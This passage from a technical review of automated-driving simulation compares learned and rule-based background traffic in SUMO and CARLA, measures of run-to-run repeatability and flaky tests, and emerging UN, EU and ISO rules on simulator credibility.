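According to Waymo's *Challenges*, there is no formal competition in 2026, but researchers can still submit results to the leaderboard. The current leaderboard uses the 2025 scoring, which, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, adds a measure for running red lights and counts time to collision only for vehicles.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues list nine learned models with scores between 0.773 and 0.787. Their own model, AutoWorld, has the highest score, 0.7865, just ahead of DecompGAIL with 0.7864. SMART has 0.781 in this list but had 0.751 in Liang's table, so much of the apparent progress since then seems to come from the new scoring. SUMO's 0.653 is therefore not comparable with the scores in this list.

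Converting old scores is also difficult. *RLFTSim* (2026) applies the 2025 weights to older results, but has to assume that the older models handled red lights perfectly. A fair comparison would require running SUMO again under the new rules.

These differences are too small for a higher rank to be a good reason to choose one learned model over another. Cornelisse suspects that, beyond a certain point, models score higher by reproducing errors in the recordings.

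### Drivers that learn from each other

Self-play trains a driver model without recordings. Copies of one neural network drive all the cars in a simulation and train by reinforcement learning, so the other drivers improve as the network does. The network's own mistakes affect what happens next in the simulation, so from the start its training includes practice in recovering from them, which recordings don't provide.

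In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driver this way in GIGAFLOW, a simulator developed at Apple. The cars covered 1.6 billion kilometres. On a single computer with eight graphics cards, GIGAFLOW simulates a combined 42 years of driving per hour across all cars, about 370,000 times real time. It can run this fast because it does not render camera images.

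The same network then beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and Waymo's recordings), although researchers had built most of those systems for one benchmark each. In simulation, it drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents. That figure does not predict its record among human drivers. As described earlier, a planner that Distelzweig and colleagues trained among copies of itself did much worse in other kinds of traffic.

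In December 2026, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues from KE:SAI, New York University and the car parts supplier Valeo released OpenGigaflow, an open-source counterpart to GIGAFLOW. They report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that it matches GIGAFLOW's benchmark results and needs one graphics card, compared with eight for the original training recipe. Its drivers learned entirely on CARLA's maps, but OpenGigaflow uses only the road layouts and replaces CARLA's game engine with its own much simpler simulator.

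It computes 10.5 million vehicle steps per second with eight graphics cards, compared with 2.8 million for *TerraZero* (2026), a similar industry system. Its speed also makes it practical for background traffic if testers have such hardware.

Good driving is not the same as human driving, however. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) used Waymo's score to measure the difference:

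| Training | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.68 |
| Self-play kept close to human data | 0.725 |
| SMART variant, 52 days of human driving | 0.755 |

Drivers trained by self-play alone scored only 0.22 for motion, and their speeds and accelerations were particularly unusual. Self-play does not teach drivers to accelerate the way people do. The SMART variant was the most realistic by this measure, but it collided more often and reached its destination less often than the drivers trained by self-play.

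Self-play traffic is therefore useful for testing whether the ego vehicle can cope with competent, assertive drivers. It is less suitable for estimating how often dangerous encounters would occur on a real road, unless human data have shaped the simulated drivers' behaviour.

### How realistic is CARLA's traffic?

CARLA's Traffic Manager has no published Waymo challenge score comparable to Liang's for SUMO. The closest measurement is in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026), which checked whether traffic in CARLA produces the same kinds of encounters as real traffic.

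Mühlenstädt and Bause represented each scene as a graph, in which every road user is a point and lines show who is following, beside or driving towards whom. A computer can search such graphs for patterns such as a cut-out, in which the car ahead changes lanes and reveals another car in front of it. They searched for 18 patterns in 17,000 scenes from six American cities, taken from the Argoverse 2 recordings, and in 2,050 scenes from six CARLA towns. Each scene lasted 11 seconds.

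| Pattern | Recordings | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| One car following another, no others nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at a junction | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Cut-out at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Following and overtaking in the same scene | 15.2% | 1.8% |

The CARLA traffic had too many simple situations and too few complicated ones. In scenes with a car ahead and another in the next lane, cars in the next lane also drove at 12 to 15 metres per second often in the recordings but rarely in CARLA.

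The traffic came from a script by Mühlenstädt and Bause that put 20 to 60 vehicles in each run, mixed several types of vehicle and driver, and added random slowdowns, so these figures do not describe the Traffic Manager's default behaviour. The roads also differed from those in the recorded data, so some of the gap may come from CARLA's towns rather than its drivers. Even so, traffic like this would produce almost no cut-outs at junctions, and a tester who wants to examine them would need to script them.

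### AlpaSim and rebuilt scenes

AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, is an alternative to CARLA's game engine rather than to SUMO's driver models. CARLA 0.9.16 can also display scenes rebuilt from recorded drives, but AlpaSim bases the whole closed-loop test on them.

KE:SAI, NVIDIA and the research group OpenDriveLab are using AlpaSim for a driving competition. The organisers test each entry on thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries, so developers cannot tune their software to a few familiar towns. The software must fit into 16 gigabytes of graphics memory. It is also meant to produce a new plan every 0.1 seconds, whereas CARLA's synchronous mode sets no such time limit.

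In November 2026, KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* presented a camera-based driving network that did better in AlpaSim than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, with 68 million parameters to Alpamayo's 10 billion. KE:SAI trained the network in less than a day on one computer with eight graphics cards and released the training recipe, so others can check the result.

Rebuilt scenes are better than CARLA's towns for testing perception on real streets, but CARLA is more convenient for testing places or events that nobody has recorded. NVIDIA describes the traffic in AlpaSim as configurable, so a test report needs to include the traffic settings, as it would for CARLA.

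### When to use rules and when to use learned drivers

Rule-based models are the better choice for large networks and long runs. They are fast enough to simulate a whole city, and SUMO's cars still follow their lanes and routes after an hour. SUMO also needs no training data for a new city, only a map and the traffic demand.

Rules also make failures easier to explain. If a SUMO driver pulls out in front of the ego vehicle, the tester can look up the gap, the driver's impatience and the rule that allowed it, then change one parameter and repeat the run. The cause of a failure is harder to find with SMART, because its output depends on 8 million learned parameters.

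Learned models are becoming easier to control, but the control is still imprecise. Distelzweig and colleagues trained simulated drivers that can be told to drive aggressively or cautiously. The aggressive ones generally drove faster and overtook more, but some drivers did not behave as instructed. AutoWorld can steer a chosen car towards a collision with the ego vehicle, and succeeded in 42% of attempts.

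The main reason to accept these drawbacks is that learned driver models behave more like people over a few seconds, especially in situations for which SUMO has no rule. Liang's examples of such situations are drivers who inch forward to signal that they want to go, three-point turns, pedestrians who cross anywhere, and cyclists who ride against traffic.

Learned models can also reproduce how drivers react to what they cannot see. People slow down before a blind corner, but SUMO gives its simulated drivers the exact position of a car hidden around it. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues gave AutoWorld lidar recordings so that it could learn from what was visible. In scenes with many hidden road users, its collision rate was 15%, compared with 58% for a similar model given only the recorded paths. Even 15% is far too high for a tester who needs to attribute a crash to the ego vehicle.

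A learned model is therefore usually worth the extra effort for a ten-second test of how the ego vehicle handles a junction, provided that the tester checks who caused each collision. SUMO is the safer choice for an hour of driving across a city. Liang suggests combining the two. SUMO could run the city's traffic while a learned model takes over the cars near the ego vehicle through TraCI and returns them to SUMO before they have time to drift.

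## Repeatable runs and test results that regulators can accept

Even with realistic background traffic, a simulated test may end differently when repeated, or give the same wrong result every time. Chance et al. distinguish precision, which is how closely repeated runs agree, from accuracy, which is how closely their average matches reality. If a simulated car stops in 40 metres in every run but the real car needs 45, the simulator is precise but not accurate.

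### Why a game engine does not repeat itself

Game engines prioritise smooth pictures over repeatability, because players rarely mind if a crash differs slightly between runs. Unless the time step is fixed, its length depends on how busy the computer is, which affects the physics. Suppose a simulation moves a car at its new speed throughout each step, as SUMO does by default, and the car brakes from 10 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared. It stops after 9.75 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds, but after 9.5 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds, so its stopping point changes if the computer is busier during the second run.

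An engine also divides its work into threads, which run at the same time on several processor cores and may finish in a different order each time. The order can change the result because computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 equals 1. Chance et al. point out that rounding alone does not make runs differ, since the same operations in the same order always produce the same error. They suspect that the order changes more often on a heavily loaded computer.

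CARLA's synchronous mode with a fixed time step stops the physics from depending on the computer's speed. The Traffic Manager also needs a seed, the number from which it generates its random numbers. With the same seed and conditions, background cars should take the same turns in every run. According to CARLA's manual, this works only in synchronous mode, and the tester has to set the seed again after every reload of the world.

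### How far CARLA's cars stray

Chance et al. measured how much variation remains between runs of CARLA 0.9.6, from 2019, in synchronous mode with fixed steps of 0.05 seconds. They ran six short scenes at a T-junction 1,000 times each. The cars had no driving software and followed fixed points on the road. During some runs, other programs loaded the processor and graphics card to as much as 95%.

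The team recorded every road user's position ten times a second and calculated the standard deviation across the runs at each moment. The table gives the largest value in each scene. The team considered a standard deviation of 1 centimetre acceptable.

| Scene | All results | Before any collision, load up to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
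| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

Collisions caused the largest deviations. When a car hit the pedestrian, even the car that was not involved began to deviate about five seconds later. Chance et al. therefore recommend ending a run at the first collision and keeping the load below 75%. That limit applies only to the computer they used, so other testers have to find their own. Giving CARLA priority over other programs reduced the variation at high load but did not remove it.

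A standard deviation can be small despite a rare but large error. If 999 of 1,000 runs were identical and one car was 30 centimetres off in the remaining run, the standard deviation would be 0.95 centimetres, which is within the limit. In a preliminary experiment, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than 10 centimetres. A tester who made only 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no such deviation.

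### When a pass becomes a failure

A difference of a few centimetres between runs does not matter if the ego vehicle passes the test either way. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) counted flaky tests in CARLA and in BeamNG, another driving simulator. They generated 1,000 random tests for most combinations of simulator and driving software, but 100 for the one with Transfuser, which was the slowest. They ran each test ten times in synchronous mode, and in CARLA they also fixed the seeds and the traffic lights.

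The table gives the share of tests whose verdict changed between runs:

| Simulator and driving software | Keeping in lane | Distance to vehicles | Distance to fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Traffic Manager | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |

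Transfuser is an end-to-end network, while Pylot is a chain of modules ending in a conventional controller. Amini and colleagues suggest that this controller corrects some of the small errors that arise when camera images differ slightly between runs. BeamNG's results were much steadier in a simpler test with one car on an empty single-lane road, where only 1% of the verdicts changed.

The odd runs can't all be discarded as glitches. When two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky tests, they found only one with something physically impossible, a street that disappeared. In seven cases with Pylot, the ego vehicle hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others.

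Running each test once misses failures. With Pylot, 19 of 1,000 tests failed the check on distance to other vehicles when each test ran once, and 66 failed it at least once when each ran ten times. For the Traffic Manager, the paper reports 645 failures with ten runs and none with one, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the verdict changed in only 66 tests.

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, used a public benchmark instead of random tests. They ran 128 scenarios ten times each in CARLA 0.9.10.1 with TransFuser++, an end-to-end system set up to behave the same way every time. In 40 scenarios (31%), the number of collisions or other violations changed between runs. At one four-way stop, the ego vehicle got through safely in one run, hit another car in a second and became deadlocked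 in a third.

Another of the 40 came from a counting error. The ego vehicle drove through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA reported from zero to five collisions. The number of collisions with other vehicles varied most, and the number with pedestrians did not vary.

Repeatable simulation is possible. Osikowicz and colleagues also ran 200 scenarios ten times each in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator, and every vehicle followed exactly the same path in all ten runs of each scenario.

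### Newer versions of CARLA

CARLA's developers have since fixed some of the causes. The changelog for version 0.9.11 lists a "fully deterministic option" for the Traffic Manager, which processes vehicles in a fixed order so that thread timing no longer matters. The same release made the lidar repeatable and gave the sensors their own seeds for random noise. Chance et al. and Osikowicz et al. both used earlier versions, so their figures may be too pessimistic for version 0.9.16.

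Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved, however. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) lists variation between identical runs as one of four obstacles to testing with CARLA. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) develops a way to find the cause of a failure that the simulator does not reproduce reliably. Neither paper measures how repeatable CARLA 0.9.16 is, so it is safest for testers to measure this on their own computers.

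### What SUMO adds to the problem

A SUMO simulation is easy to repeat on its own, because SUMO uses the same seed in every run unless the user changes it. When SUMO is linked to CARLA, however, its drivers react to an ego vehicle whose position may differ slightly from run to run.

Under SUMO's rules, such a difference can change what a vehicle does. In the motorway example, a car with default settings pulls out only if the ego vehicle is at least 72.5 metres behind. Suppose the gap is 72.505 metres when the car needs to change lanes to overtake the lorry, so it cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle. In the next run the ego vehicle is one centimetre further forward, a deviation that Chance et al. would accept, and the car doesn't cut in. The ego vehicle is closing in at 8 metres per second, so the gap keeps shrinking and the car has to wait until the ego vehicle has passed.

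From then on, the traffic can develop differently. Even with the same seed, a driver may receive a different random number if other vehicles reach the same stretch of road in a different order.

To find out why combined runs differ, a tester can record the ego vehicle's path in one run and replay it in SUMO several times without CARLA. If SUMO's vehicles move identically each time, the variation comes from CARLA, the driving software or the link between the two simulators.

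A second simulator can also serve as a check, but only if it runs the whole test independently. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) discusses combining results from several simulators, on the idea that a result is more reliable if they agree. SUMO and CARLA cannot check each other this way when they are linked, because each computes a different part of the same run. Agreement is weaker evidence if both simulators make the same simplification, such as brakes that respond too quickly.

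### A practical procedure

The following steps combine the advice from these studies and extend it to SUMO:

1. Record the versions of all programs, the hardware, the time step and every seed, including those for sensor noise and the driving software.
2. Check that each run starts with the same vehicles. CARLA does not record how many of the requested vehicles it managed to create, as *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* notes.
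3. Run one test ten times with the same seeds. Save the positions of all vehicles and the load on the computer at every step, and end each run at the first collision.
4. Find the first step at which any vehicle's position differs by more than the chosen limit, such as 1 centimetre. The vehicle that deviates first is a good clue to the cause.
5. Repeat the test with other seeds to see how much the result depends on the traffic.
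6. Report the number of failures and runs, the smallest distance to another vehicle, and any runs that were left out, with the reason.

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each. At five minutes per run, this takes 25 hours. Amini and colleagues reduced the effort by training a classifier to predict, after a single run, whether a test was likely to be flaky. With Pylot, their method used 3,631 runs instead of the 10,000 needed to run every test ten times, but the failures it found were somewhat less severe.

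Ten runs are enough to notice frequent variation but not to rule out a rare failure. If a test passes n independent runs, the highest failure probability that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an automated vehicle completes ten runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability of failure per run is 26%. It takes 59 runs without a failure to bring that limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. These figures apply only if the runs differ, for example because each has its own seed, since ten identical runs provide no more evidence than one.

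Comparisons between software versions need the same care. If the old version fails three runs out of ten and the new one fails one out of ten, the difference could easily be due to chance. Two equally good versions with four failures between them would show a gap at least this large more than half the time.

### From the simulator to the road

A perfectly repeatable simulator is not necessarily accurate. MetaDrive repeats every run exactly, but the scenarios Osikowicz and colleagues ran in it had no pedestrians or cyclists.

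The direct way to measure accuracy is to drive the same manoeuvre with the same car in simulation and on a track, and compare the results. The SUMO and CARLA work described earlier covers only parts of this comparison. For perception, the AstaZero study found that CARLA's lidar intensities still differed from real ones after correction. For motion, the Michigan track tests produced some of the same kinds of crash as the simulation, but crash types alone do not show how closely the car's braking or path matched.

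CARLA's own evidence on vehicle motion is also limited. According to the changelog, the developers compared the weights of all cars with those of real ones for version 0.9.6, but weight is only one of the things that determine how a car brakes.

The cut-in shows how accurate the simulation has to be. After a one-second reaction time, the ego vehicle is 7 metres behind the other car and still 8 metres per second faster. Braking at 5 metres per second squared closes the gap by another 6.4 metres before the speeds match, leaving 0.6 metres between them. If the real brakes respond just 0.1 seconds later than the simulated ones, the ego vehicle comes 0.8 metres closer and hits the other car. A perception system that recognises the car 0.1 seconds later on real images than on CARLA's has the same effect.

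A simulator can thus be accurate enough for one test and not for another. An error of 0.1 seconds would hardly matter if the other car pulled out 40 metres ahead.

### The new UN rules

Regulators have begun to require evidence that simulators are accurate enough. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, voted on 24 June 2026 for the first international rules for driverless vehicles. There are two sets because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle and other countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries without this system, such as the United States.

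Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The UN (2026) notified its member countries of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than one fifth of the participating countries object, the draft is considered adopted and enters into force after six months, so the earliest possible date is the end of January 2027.

Manufacturers will have to combine simulation with tests on tracks and public roads. According to UN News (2026), they must also ensure that their virtual testing tools "meet strict credibility criteria". Passing a fixed list of tests is less important than in older vehicle rules. In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which includes reports from the negotiations, Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on three other things:

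- the manufacturer's system for managing safety
- a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough
- monitoring of the vehicles once they are on the road

A manufacturer who relies on simulation therefore needs to explain why its simulator is good enough for each claim. The level of detail authorities will expect is still being worked out. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* explains the requirements with examples and gives guidance on the credibility of simulation. In April 2026, the engineers' society SAE proposed a change to these explanations (SAE, *ADS*, 2026). Under the proposal, an assessor could ask for additional scenarios, and the authority would use its own tests to check whether the manufacturer's results were accurate.

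### The rules in the EU

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 already sets binding EU rules for approving automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It includes criteria for judging results from a virtual toolchain, meaning all the models and programs used in a simulation. So far, manufacturers have been able to register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year in the EU under a small-series scheme.

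The Commission amended these rules in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The regulation adds requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h, as a step towards lifting the limit for this use. Its changes to the existing assessment rules concern turning distances and the supervision of suppliers rather than simulation.

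Simulation also counts as evidence for less automated cars. The UN rules for driver control assistance systems, which leave the driver responsible, include an annex on assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains.

### ISO/PAS 34506

The rules require a credible simulator, but manufacturers and authorities have lacked an agreed method for assessing one. On 7 October 2026, ISO (2026) published such a method as ISO/PAS 34506:2026, *Qualification of virtual test environments*. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) needs less agreement than a full ISO standard, and ISO can publish it sooner.

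Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes three levels of qualification, which cover how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. Following the standard can support an application under UN Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements. ISO's March 2026 draft covered both open-loop and closed-loop tests, so a combined SUMO and CARLA test would probably fall within its scope.

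The method will probably need updating. A representative of Wayve, which develops automated driving software and contributed to the document, hopes it will be extended to the latest simulation methods.

### What one SUMO and CARLA test would need

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use the two simulators to show that its car avoids a collision on a dry motorway when another car cuts in 15 metres ahead. The table suggests what it would have to document and check:

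| Part of the test | Document | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's motion | CARLA version, mass, tyre and brake settings | Brake delay and stopping distance of the real car on a track |
| Sensors | Positions, settings and noise | Detection distances in recordings from the real sensors |
| The cut-in | Script, or SUMO driver parameters | Gaps, speeds and durations of recorded cut-ins |
| Other traffic | SUMO version, demand and driver models | Speeds and gaps on similar motorways |
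| Link | Time step, map offset, vehicle lengths | Clocks, positions and speeds in both simulators |
| Runs | Seeds, number of runs, computer load, excluded runs | Spread between repeated runs |

This covers most of what ISO calls performance. The manufacturer would also have to describe how it develops the simulation, for example who converted the map, who checked it, and which tests the team repeats after an update. Even a small CARLA update may change how the cars brake.

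Testers have to use the simulator within the limits of the evidence for its accuracy. If the manufacturer has compared simulated braking with real braking only on dry roads at 20 to 35 metres per second, the simulation does not support claims about braking in rain.

The manufacturer should set the required accuracy before looking at the results. If track tests show that the simulated gap can be wrong by up to 1 metre, a run that ends with 0.6 metres to spare should not count as a pass. Runs this close are also the most useful to repeat on the track with a soft dummy car, because a small simulation error could reverse the result.
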